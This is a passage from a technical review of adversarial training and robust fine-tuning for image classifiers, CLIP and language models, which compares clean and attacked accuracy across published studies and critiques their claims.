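Chiang and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they may have tuned their method to the test images. They checked the results on ImageNetV2, which they had not used for tuning, and found a similar gain of 0.4 points at their chosen radius.

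### Accuracy under attack

Herrmann and colleagues state that neither they nor AdvProp's creators were concerned with adversarial robustness. The papers on AdvProp, Fast AdvProp and both pyramid methods evaluate the trained networks on clean accuracy and on shifts such as corruption or changes of style, not on accuracy under an attack such as AutoAttack.

AdvProp trains separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, and the finished network uses only the clean ones. Xie and colleagues also measured clean accuracy with the auxiliary layers, which process the adversarial images during training. B7 scored 83.3%, 1.2 points below ordinary training, and B0 scored 73.7%, 3.6 points below. B3 scored 78.6%, close to the 78.2% it reached when trained only on adversarial images.

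The loss of clean accuracy thus reappears when the network runs in the mode it used for adversarial images. That mode may be more robust, and the shared weights may make the main mode somewhat more robust too, but only attacking both modes could show this.

Rusak and colleagues attacked a network trained on independent adversarial noise, using the same $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.001 as for their other networks. It classified 28.6% of images correctly, compared with 28.1% after training with Gaussian noise, so the learned noise gave almost no extra protection. The standard ImageNet radius of 4/255 allows changes nearly 16 times as large, so the network would probably classify few images correctly at that radius.

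## Experiments on fine-tuning pretrained image encoders

Adversarially fine-tuning a pretrained image model takes much less computation than adversarial training from scratch, but it usually still lowers clean accuracy. Several papers report gains in clean accuracy, but mostly over earlier robust models. Raising the perturbation radius gradually and keeping the tuned model's outputs close to the original's both reduce the drop in clean accuracy.

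This evidence is almost entirely about adversarial robustness. The main experiments by Jeddi and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Ngnawé and colleagues don't include ImageNet-C, and neither do those for PMG-AFT and FARE, two methods for fine-tuning the image model CLIP. Adversarial noise training, which also fine-tunes a pretrained network, did improve accuracy on ImageNet-C.

### A ten-epoch schedule

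Jeddi and colleagues start with a classifier trained on clean images, then train it on PGD examples for ten epochs (passes through the data). The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, starts small, rises over the first few epochs and then falls quickly. The slow start is meant to keep the network from losing what it learned from clean images, and the fast decay is meant to end training before the network overfits.

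They based the fast decay on an experiment with six learning-rate schedules, all starting from the same CIFAR-10 network. Holding each learning rate for longer made the network more robust on training images but less accurate on test images, both clean and attacked.

The table compares their method with ordinary training and with PGD training from scratch. The attack is 20-step PGD, with a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 2/255 on ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent.

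| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 / 0.0 | 82 / 0.0 | 76.0 / 0.1 |
| PGD from scratch | 87.3 / 45.8 | 62 / 20.5 | 68.0 / 45.0 |
| Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 88.2 / 51.7 | 68.2 / 23.3 | 69.5 / 43.0 |

Clean accuracy after fine-tuning was 6.9 points lower than with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 13.9 lower on CIFAR-100 and 6.5 lower on ImageNet, although the paper concludes that the method improves robustness without sacrificing accuracy on natural images. The CIFAR-10 networks differ slightly in size. Compared with PGD training on ImageNet, fine-tuning gained 1.5 points on clean images but lost 2.0 under attack.

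Jeddi and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack or any other attack stronger than PGD, so the robust accuracies may be too high. This doesn't affect the losses in clean accuracy.

The saving in computation also depends on whether a trained network is already available. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning took 486 minutes and PGD training took about 5,000. Ordinary training of the same network took about 750 minutes, so the 486 minutes can't include it. Without a trained network, the total would be about 1,240 minutes, which is about a quarter of the PGD training time rather than a tenth.

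Better pretraining improved both clean and adversarial accuracy. A ResNet-50 pretrained on a billion-scale set of weakly labelled images reached 74.5% on clean ImageNet images and 50.5% under attack, although the adversarial fine-tuning used only ImageNet. The paper doesn't give this network's clean accuracy before adversarial fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the 74.5% how much it lost.

### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

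Li and colleagues studied how fine-tuning a pretrained model on only clean images affects its robustness. Their study shows whether accuracy and robustness conflict even without adversarial training, though it doesn't test the ten-epoch method directly.

One study fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million images, on five datasets and repeatedly attacked it during training with 15-step PGD at a radius of 1/255. On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% after 400 updates, then fell to about 10% by the end. The other datasets also showed a trade-off, which was steeper when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as bird species.

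The experiment covered seven fine-tuning strategies. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, and linear probing updates only the final classification layer. BitFit updates only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. The other four add small sets of parameters to the network and train them. For each strategy, Li and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy throughout training and measured the area under the Pareto frontier. An area of 1 would mean perfect accuracy on both.

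| Dataset | BitFit | Compacter | LoRA | (IA)³ | Adapter | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | **0.21** | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | **0.10** | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.33 | **0.34** | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.14 | **0.15** | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
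| Stanford Dogs | 0.08 | **0.09** | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The paper recommends BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter, which adds small modules around the attention layers, for complex ones. The evidence for Compacter is weak because BitFit is within 0.01 of it on all three harder datasets, and differences that small could be mostly rounding. The abstract also reports that Compacter is 57.5% above the average on Caltech-256, but the areas in the table give 24%, and 57.5% matches the result for Stanford Dogs.

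Li and colleagues explain the trade-off with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. Early updates adapt general features from pretraining, and later ones add features that predict the new classes but are easy to reverse. To support this, they analyse a linear classifier with $d$ weak features, of which fine-tuning updates $k$ weights. They derive that 99% accuracy requires each feature to have a mean of at least

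$$\eta\ \ge\ \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}},$$

so updating more weights would let the model rely on weaker features. The derivation has a mistake, because it treats every updated weight as if it came with a new, independent feature. In their model, full fine-tuning doubles all the weights on the weak features, which leaves every prediction the same and so can't change the $\eta$ required. The explanation may still be right, but the support for it comes from the experiments.

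With unfamiliar image styles, by contrast, Li and colleagues saw no sign of a trade-off. They fine-tuned the model on one style from DomainNet, such as clip art, and tested it on others. Accuracy on the new styles rose along with ordinary test accuracy and then levelled off. Full fine-tuning did best here, peaking at about 73%, although it had one of the smaller areas on most of the other datasets. Li and colleagues left data corruption to future work.

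### When a fixed radius stalls training

The networks in the ten-epoch experiments had learned their classes before the adversarial phase. Ngnawé and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a model has to learn new classes and become robust at the same time. They fine-tuned six models with ordinary pretraining on five datasets for 50 epochs.

Accuracy on the new classes rose from the first epoch with ordinary fine-tuning, but with a fixed adversarial radius of 4/255 it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, about epoch 25 on a dataset of car models and after epoch 30 on a dataset of aircraft. Longer delays were associated with lower final clean accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. A difficult task could cause both the delay and the low accuracy, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the delay lowers accuracy.

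Their remedy is to let the model learn the classes first. If $\epsilon_g$ is the target radius and $t$ the epoch, training uses

$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \epsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] \epsilon_g & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

They set $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$, so the first quarter of training is ordinary fine-tuning and only the last quarter uses the full radius.

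They compared the results using expected robustness, their average of accuracy over test radii:

$$\text{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon_g]}(f)=\frac{1}{\epsilon_g}\int_0^{\epsilon_g}\text{Acc}_{\epsilon}(f)\,d\epsilon.$$

In practice they measure accuracy at every multiple of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, with $A_i$ the accuracy at a radius of $i/255$, this gives

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12A_0+A_1+A_2+A_3+\tfrac12A_4\right).$$

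Expected robustness suits a setting in which attacks of every strength up to the target are equally likely. In the reported results, it is usually within a few points of the midpoint between clean accuracy and accuracy at the target radius, so a large gain in clean accuracy can outweigh a loss of accuracy under attack. For example, on dog breeds, the schedule raised the clean accuracy of Swin, a vision transformer, from 61.9% to 72.7% but lowered its accuracy under attack from 26.9% to 24.3%. Its expected robustness rose from 44.2% to 48.5%.

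The next table gives averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset at 4/255, calculated from the published results.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 38.2 | 20.6 | 29.2 |
| Rising | 76.2 | 36.0 | 56.6 |

The schedule improved clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations. It improved accuracy under attack in 21 of them, often because the model had barely learned the task with the fixed radius. Where the fixed radius had worked reasonably well, the schedule sometimes reduced robustness slightly while improving clean accuracy.

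These results compare the schedule with adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed radius. The schedule still loses some clean accuracy relative to ordinary fine-tuning. In tests of Swin and another transformer, Ngnawé and colleagues report that a fixed radius of 4/255 cost at least 10% of clean accuracy on every dataset. Swin scored 80.0% on Caltech-256 with the fixed radius, so ordinary fine-tuning must have reached about 90%. The schedule reached 85.4%. Doubling the target radius to 8/255 lowered the schedule's clean accuracy in all 30 combinations, by 0.9 to 18.2 points.

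The timing of the increase matters too. The next table shows Swin on the car dataset, with a target of 4/255.

| Epochs over which the radius rises | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full radius from the start | 60.2 | 31.9 | 45.9 |
| 0 to 30 | 78.4 | 44.7 | 63.4 |
| 5 to 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| 12 to 37 | 84.7 | 43.2 | 66.4 |
| 12 to 50 | 84.8 | 35.8 | 63.3 |
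| Jump to the full radius at 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Both scores improve at first as the increase becomes gentler, since a model that fails to learn the cars is neither accurate nor robust. The sudden jump destroyed what the model had learned, and it never recovered. Once both scores have improved, clean accuracy trades off against robustness. Moving from the 5-to-25 schedule to the standard one gains 3.6 points on clean images but loses 5.4 under attack.

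Stronger attacks barely changed these results. Ngnawé and colleagues mainly used ten steps of APGD, but they also ran AutoAttack on Swin for cars and aircraft. AutoAttack lowered the scheduled models' accuracy by at most another 1.2 points.

### Starting from a robust model

Adversarial pretraining can give much more robustness at about the same clean accuracy. On the aircraft dataset, an adversarially pretrained Swin fine-tuned at a fixed radius of 4/255 reached 74.0% on clean images and 56.5% under attack, while an ordinary Swin fine-tuned with the rising radius reached 73.8% and 32.0%. Using the rising radius on the adversarially pretrained Swin raised clean accuracy to 77.2% but lowered accuracy under attack to 49.9%, so its benefit there was less clear. But adversarial pretraining takes a lot of compute, and most publicly available models haven't had it.

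RiFT also starts from an adversarially trained network, but it fine-tunes on clean images. It finds the layer that matters least for robustness and updates only that layer, which recovers about 1.5 points of clean accuracy. This gain is relative to the adversarially trained network, so it has to be compared with the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, which was 7.9 points for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

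### Three losses for CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, trained together on 400 million images with text so that matching pairs get similar vectors. It can therefore classify images without training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. For each class $k$, the text encoder processes a prompt $t_k$ such as "A photo of a dog", and the class score is

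$$f_k(\phi,x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big).$$

Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP usually updates only the image encoder, using one dataset. The model is then tested on many others. The encoder may become robust on the training classes but lose accuracy on other classes.

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the first of these methods, TeCoA. It is adversarial training with CLIP's text vectors as the classifier. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the loss is

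$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\log\frac{\exp f_y(\phi,z)}{\sum_k\exp f_k(\phi,z)}.$$

"Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models" reports that its fine-tuning method, TeCoA, raised accuracy under attack by more than 31 points over the original CLIP, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. In later tests, TeCoA considerably lowered clean accuracy on datasets the model wasn't fine-tuned on.

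*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) gives two reasons for this. TeCoA's loss depends only on the training classes, so nothing stops the encoder from distorting its vectors for other classes. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so lengths can change freely during fine-tuning. These changes don't affect zero-shot classification, but they can disrupt larger systems that use CLIP's vectors directly.

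PMG-AFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, adds two penalties to TeCoA's loss. Let $P(x)$ be the tuned model's class probabilities for an image, $P_0(x)$ the original CLIP's, and $z$ the adversarial image. The loss is

$$L_{\text{PMG}}=L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\text{KL}\big(P(z)\,\|\,P_0(z)\big)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(P(z)\,\|\,P(x)\big),$$

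where KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first penalty keeps the tuned model close to the original on adversarial images. The second, like the penalty in TRADES, discourages different predictions on clean and adversarial versions of an image. Both weights are 1 in the main experiments.

FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, drops the labels and the text encoder altogether. Its loss is

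$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the original image encoder. The tuned encoder has to give an attacked image the vector that the original gave the clean one. PMG-AFT instead compares the two models on the attacked image, where the original may itself be wrong. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a class score can change by at most $2/\|\phi_0(x)\|_2$ times the distance between the new and old vectors. The clean loss is therefore small wherever fine-tuning reproduces the original vectors closely, but the proof can't guarantee that it will do so on unfamiliar images.

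LORE, a later method, also matches the original vectors but adds an explicit limit on how far the vectors of clean images can move.

### Clean and attacked accuracy for CLIP

Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of CLIP on Tiny ImageNet at a radius of 1/255. The table gives average accuracy in percent across 16 datasets, including Tiny ImageNet.

| Model | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
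|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 60.0 | 17.4 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.8 | 13.8 | – |
| TeCoA | 47.0 | 27.0 | 10.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.7 | 32.0 | 17.9 |

The paper's abstract reports that PMG-AFT improves clean accuracy by 8.72 points over TeCoA. Compared with the original CLIP, PMG-AFT lost 4.3 points.

It was still about a point more accurate than an ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP, the usual matched baseline. But Tiny ImageNet is narrow enough that ordinary fine-tuning also made CLIP forget other classes, and this baseline had no penalty for moving away from the original model. A better control would be clean fine-tuning with a similar penalty.

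With only the penalty for differing from the original CLIP, clean accuracy was 58.3% and accuracy under PGD was 28.4%. Adding the second penalty raised accuracy under PGD to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%.

AutoAttack lowered every model's accuracy much further than PGD did, but PMG-AFT stayed ahead of TeCoA under both.

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a larger CLIP on ImageNet for two epochs, which took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. They attacked the models with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The table lists ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA used in training, separately from the average over 13 other datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at 2/255 and at 4/255.

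| Model (training radius) | ImageNet | Average of 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 73.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 / 62.3 / 37.3 | 60.0 / 43.6 / 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 / 46.1 / 16.6 | 67.0 / 43.1 / 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 / 60.6 / 44.3 | 54.2 / 42.3 / 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 / 52.4 / 33.3 | 61.1 / 45.9 / 32.4 |

On ImageNet, TeCoA appears to improve both clean and robust accuracy over the original CLIP. However, it was fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels and the original was not. Ordinary fine-tuning on those labels would probably have raised clean accuracy too, so the 5.3-point gain doesn't rule out that the adversarial part of the training reduced clean accuracy.

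On the other 13 datasets, every robust model lost clean accuracy. FARE lost 6.1 points relative to the original CLIP at radius 2/255 and 12.0 at 4/255, though its clean accuracy was about 7 points higher than TeCoA's at the same radius. FARE protected less than TeCoA against the stronger attack at 2/255, but was better on all three averages at 4/255.

Nearly half of FARE's accuracy loss at 2/255 comes from one dataset of satellite images, EuroSAT, where accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4%. The average loss on the other 12 datasets was about 3.3 points. ImageNet photographs don't look much like satellite images, so fine-tuning on ImageNet may not have kept the encoder close to the original on satellite images.

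Two of the 13 datasets test changes of style, which is the closest evidence here on robustness to anything other than an attack. FARE at 2/255 lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 87.9% to 85.5% and left accuracy on sketches almost unchanged, at 59.7% compared with 59.6%. TeCoA at the same radius scored 80.1% on ImageNet-R and 58.4% on sketches. These results provide little evidence about robustness to noise, blur or fog.

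FARE and PMG-AFT can't be ranked from these tables, because the two papers used different sizes of CLIP, training data, radii and test sets.

Schlarmann and colleagues also put the tuned encoders into LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest of it. LLaVA's average score on clean captioning and question-answering tasks was 76.2 with the original CLIP, 71.1 with FARE at 2/255 and 61.6 with TeCoA at 2/255. They then tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, using 10,000 attack steps at a radius of 4/255. This worked in all 150 trials with the original encoder and in three with FARE trained at 2/255. None of the 150 attacks worked with FARE trained at 4/255, but the clean score fell to 65.0.

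## Comparisons across many published models

Among published models, those with higher clean accuracy usually do better on corrupted images as well. This correlation is weak evidence of whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Accurate models tend to have more training data, larger networks or better designs, each of which can raise both scores, so the correlation could appear even if adversarial training would lower clean accuracy in every model. Measuring its effect requires comparing an adversarially trained model with the same model trained without it.

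Large comparisons are more useful for judging whether gains on one test carry over to another and how gains from adversarial training compare with gains from more data.

### The ImageNet testbed

The largest comparison on images is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. It describes 78 models as ordinary, 86 as trained or designed for robustness and 30 as trained on much more data. (These add up to 194, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

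The table shows percentage scores for some of the ordinary networks. The corruption score averages over more corruptions than ImageNet-C's 15, so ResNet-50 scores 41.6% here instead of 39.2%. The last column averages accuracy under four PGD attacks, with radii of 0.5/255 and 2/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.1 and 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. All four are weaker than the usual attack with radius 4/255.

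| Network | Clean | Corruptions | Weak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 21.6 | 24 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 20 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 31.3 | 20 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | 21 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 47.8 | 22 |
| PNASNet-5 | 82.7 | 61.8 | 29 |

Models that are more accurate on clean images tend to be more accurate on corrupted ones, with exceptions. VGG-16 is 1.8 points more accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images but 3.7 points less accurate on corrupted ones. Accuracy under attack is barely related to clean accuracy. AlexNet withstands attacks slightly better than ResNet-152, which is 22 points more accurate on clean images.

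### Adversarially trained networks in the testbed

Comparing versions of a single network removes the differences in size and design. All the networks below are ResNet-50s.

| Training | Clean | Corruptions | Weak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | 21 |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon=4/255$ | 62.4 | 32.4 | 60 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.3 | 40.7 | 64 |
| Gaussian noise with an adversarial search | 67.9 | 40.6 | 63 |
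| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | 34 |
| Large set of extra images | 81.2 | 54.0 | 21 |

The adversarially trained network has 62.4% clean accuracy. Ordinary networks at that level, such as small versions of ShuffleNet and MnasNet, would score about 25% on corrupted images. Its effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts, is around 7 or 8 points. But it still scores 9 points lower on corrupted images than an ordinary ResNet-50.

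The two networks trained with noise provide a rough control for the adversarial search, because they used noise of the same strength and only one added the search. Adding it lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points without improving either robustness score. However, the attacks are too weak to test the search's intended benefit well, and stronger ones might favour the adversarially trained networks. Different groups also trained many of these models, so their other settings may not match.

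Extra images raised clean accuracy by 5 points and corruption accuracy by 12, but did nothing for accuracy under attack.

### AdvProp under attack

The testbed also helps answer whether networks trained with AdvProp resist attacks, which AdvProp's own paper left open. It includes EfficientNets trained using AutoAugment, with and without AdvProp. The table gives the change from adding AdvProp, in percentage points.

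| Network | Clean | Corruptions | Weak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | −0.2 | +2.5 | +15.9 |
| B2 | 0.0 | +1.7 | +15.4 |
| B3 | 0.0 | +5.1 | +19.3 |
| B4 | +0.1 | +5.3 | +16.5 |
| B5 | +0.7 | +5.5 | +17.7 |
| B6 | +0.6 | +5.2 | +16.4 |

AdvProp therefore gives limited protection against weak attacks with little or no loss of clean accuracy. B5 falls from 84.3% on clean images to an average of 50.2% under the four attacks, while the ResNet-50 trained only on adversarial images loses 2 or 3 points. An average over four attacks can also hide a near-total failure against the strongest one, and the comparison did not include AutoAttack.

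Another B7 in the testbed weakens the case that the corruption gain requires adversarial training. B7 scored 62.8% on corruptions with AutoAugment and 68.9% with AdvProp added, but it scored 69.1% without adversarial training when it used RandAugment, a simpler scheme of random edits. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with AdvProp (85.1% vs. 84.7%). On B5, corruption accuracy was much lower with RandAugment than with AdvProp (63.4% vs. 67.8%).

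### Whether the gains reach natural images

The testbed's main purpose was to test whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to unaltered photographs from new sources. It doesn't for most of these natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, the newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 has an effective robustness of only 0.5 points, meaning its accuracy there is about what its lower clean accuracy predicts.

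The researchers also left out the ordinary models and calculated how well effective robustness on artificial changes predicts effective robustness on natural ones. The table gives some of the correlations, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is none.

| Natural shift | With corruption score | With score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual scenes) | 0.06 | −0.19 |
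| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring video frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring video frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

The high correlations are for the two video tests. A model passes on a clip only if it correctly classifies every frame in a group of up to 21 that look nearly the same to people. The worst of several small changes decides the result, much as in an adversarial test, so it makes sense that adversarial training helps. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust.

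Even there, the gain usually didn't make up for the loss of clean accuracy. The adversarially trained versions were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the first video test and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

Artistic images are an exception. On ImageNet-R, a network with adversarial training and extra denoising layers was 5.7 points more accurate than its baseline, despite lower clean accuracy. These results don't show how much of the gain came from the denoising layers. An AdvProp network scored 57.8%, the highest of any model trained without extra data.

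The correlations are also less precise than they look. Many of the 204 models are closely related, such as versions of ResNet-50 with a slightly different filter, so they don't count as independent evidence.

### Corruption leaderboards

RobustBench is best known for ranking models by accuracy under AutoAttack, but it also ranks models on common corruptions. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues added a second set of ImageNet corruptions, ImageNet-3DCC, which they consider more realistic. By February 2026, they had not updated the project's code for 11 months, so its rankings may leave out strong recent models.

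On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small images, adversarial training ranks near the top mostly when combined with other methods. In a 2025 copy of the RobustBench ranking, AugMix with RLAT, the layer-perturbing method of Kireev and colleagues, is tenth with 88.5% corruption accuracy. The sixth entry, at 89.6%, has the same scores as their version of this combination that adds AugMix's extra penalty. A network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks is twelfth.

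Entries with no adversarial training score very close to these. AugMix alone ranks seventh with 89.1% and ninth with 88.8%, on different networks, and PRIME, which uses random edits, ranks eighth with 89.05%. A half-point difference between different networks is not evidence for or against adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues ran matched experiments, which are more informative, and found a small gain from adding RLAT to AugMix.

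The community table *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* collects scores from published papers. Its three best entries are models much larger than ResNet-50, which has an mCE of 76.7.

| Model | mCE | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (ViT-g/14) | 28.2 | Yes |
| CAFormer-B36 | 30.8 | Yes |
| MAE with DAT (ViT-H) | 31.4 | No |

Only the third uses adversarial training. It combines discrete adversarial training (DAT) with MAE, a pretraining method in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images. It comes within about 3 points of DINOv2 without extra data, but the ranking doesn't include the same network without DAT, so it can't separate the effect of adversarial training from the effects of the network's size and pretraining.

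### Vision foundation models in 2026

Newer measurements confirm that large-scale pretraining leaves models fairly accurate on mildly damaged images. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP and DINOv2 models on nine types of perturbation, including JPEG compression, noise, fog and blur. CLIP classified images zero-shot, while DINOv2, pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, had a classification layer trained on top. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

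| Test images | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.4 | 86.6 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| Fog | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0 | 85.7 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Frosted glass | 59.0 | 82.9 |
| Average of all nine perturbations | 63.9 | 84.7 |

DINOv2 lost 1.9 points on average and CLIP lost 4.5. Neither shows the collapse on fog and contrast that Rusak and colleagues found in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The severities differ from ImageNet-C's, so these losses aren't comparable with the ones measured there.

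Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as generally non-robust, because they also measured how far damage moves an image's embedding, the vector that the model produces for it. If $x_k$ are the perturbed versions of an image, their measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the vectors:

$$R(f,x)=\min_{c}\ \max_k\ \|f(x_k)-c\|_2.$$

A radius of 0 means the damage has no effect on the vector, and the maximum is 1. Accuracy generally fell as the radius increased, but a model with a larger radius can still classify most images correctly.

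By this measure, larger models didn't consistently have more stable embeddings. The larger DINOv2 model was more robust than the smaller one, but larger CLIP models were generally less robust than smaller ones.

They also fine-tuned CLIP on ordinary perturbations, with no adversary. If $f$ is the original encoder, $f'$ the tuned one and $P(x,k)$ a perturbed image, the method minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\Big[\cos\big(f'(x),f'(P(x,k))\big)+\lambda\cos\big(f(x),f'(x)\big)\Big].$$

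The first term keeps the vectors of clean and perturbed images close together, and the second keeps the tuned encoder close to the original on clean images. Clean accuracy stayed almost the same with $\lambda=1$ but fell without the second term. FARE, which uses adversarial perturbations, also keeps the tuned encoder close to the original, so this constraint seems useful whether or not the perturbations are adversarial.

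The main experiment trained only on JPEG compression and reported more stable embeddings, not higher accuracy on damaged images. It therefore doesn't show that the method would improve an ImageNet-C score, which depends on corruptions the model hasn't seen.

### Large language models and AdvGLUE++

Large language models can do GLUE's tasks from a prompt, without being fine-tuned on them. Recent work often tests these models on AdvGLUE++, the newer set of attacks from *DecodingTrust*.

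Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, used AdvGLUE to test LLaMA-2 and Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tests covered sentiment, duplicate questions and entailment, with sentences altered by methods such as TextBugger and TextFooler. None of the models had adversarial fine-tuning. The authors wanted to see how compressing a model or fine-tuning it for another purpose changes its robustness.

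The compression method replaces a large weight matrix with two thin ones. A matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns has $nm$ weights, while the two thin matrices have $r(n+m)$ in total, where $r$ is much smaller than $n$ or $m$. For example, with $n=m=4096$ and $r=512$, the count drops from 16.8 million to 4.2 million.

Asante and colleagues report that compression generally improved adversarial robustness. But they measure robustness as the drop in accuracy from GLUE to AdvGLUE++, and that drop can also shrink because clean accuracy fell.

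They found that fine-tuning models on mathematics or programming could make them more vulnerable to adversarial text. This is another reason to compare adversarial fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning as well as with the original model.

The prompt can also affect a model's score. In a separate test of moral judgement, compressed models did worse when the prompt contained only the question and partly recovered when it included worked examples. AdvGLUE scores could change similarly. A fair comparison should use the same prompts for clean and altered sentences, try several wordings, and count an answer that names none of the allowed labels as wrong. Leaving such answers out would raise the score of a model that doesn't answer difficult items.

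### Test items in the training data

High scores from recent language models may partly reflect memorization, because the labelled examples in GLUE and AdvGLUE are public and could be in the models' web training data.

Training on benchmark data can make the gap between a model's clean and adversarial accuracy look too large or too small. If the model has memorised only the original GLUE sentences, its clean accuracy is too high and the gap looks too large. It might also correctly label lightly misspelled versions of those sentences, which would make it seem robust to typos. If it was trained on the altered sentences with their labels, the gap looks too small.

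Release dates can help show whether a model was pretrained on the benchmark. LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, before the annotated test set, so its pretraining data can't have included the test labels, though it may have included the development set. If such a model did much better on the development items than on the test items, after allowing for their different mix of attacks, that would suggest it was trained on the development set. For later models, the better check is to write new sentences and generate new attacks on them.

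Image models have a related problem. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* notes that models trained on a billion Instagram images do very well on ImageNet-R, but their training images may include the kinds of drawings and other artworks that the benchmark uses as unfamiliar inputs. Web images can also contain blur, noise and compression, so CLIP's training data may include corruptions that are new to a network trained on ImageNet.

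### Pretraining compared with adversarial fine-tuning

More pretraining has usually raised both scores more than adversarial training has. The table gives changes in percentage points. "Altered" means the official AdvGLUE average for text and the testbed's corruption score for images.

| Change | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| BERT to RoBERTa | +5.7 | +16.5 |
| SMART added to RoBERTa | +1.2 | +3.5 |
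| SMART added to BERT | −0.1 | −3.4 |
| Extra images for ResNet-50 | +5.1 | +12.4 |
| AdvProp added to EfficientNet-B5 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| ResNet-50 trained only on adversarial images | −13.7 | −9.2 |

RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer on much more text, so most of the first gain probably comes from pretraining. The comparison isn't exact, because both kinds of model were used to select AdvGLUE's items.

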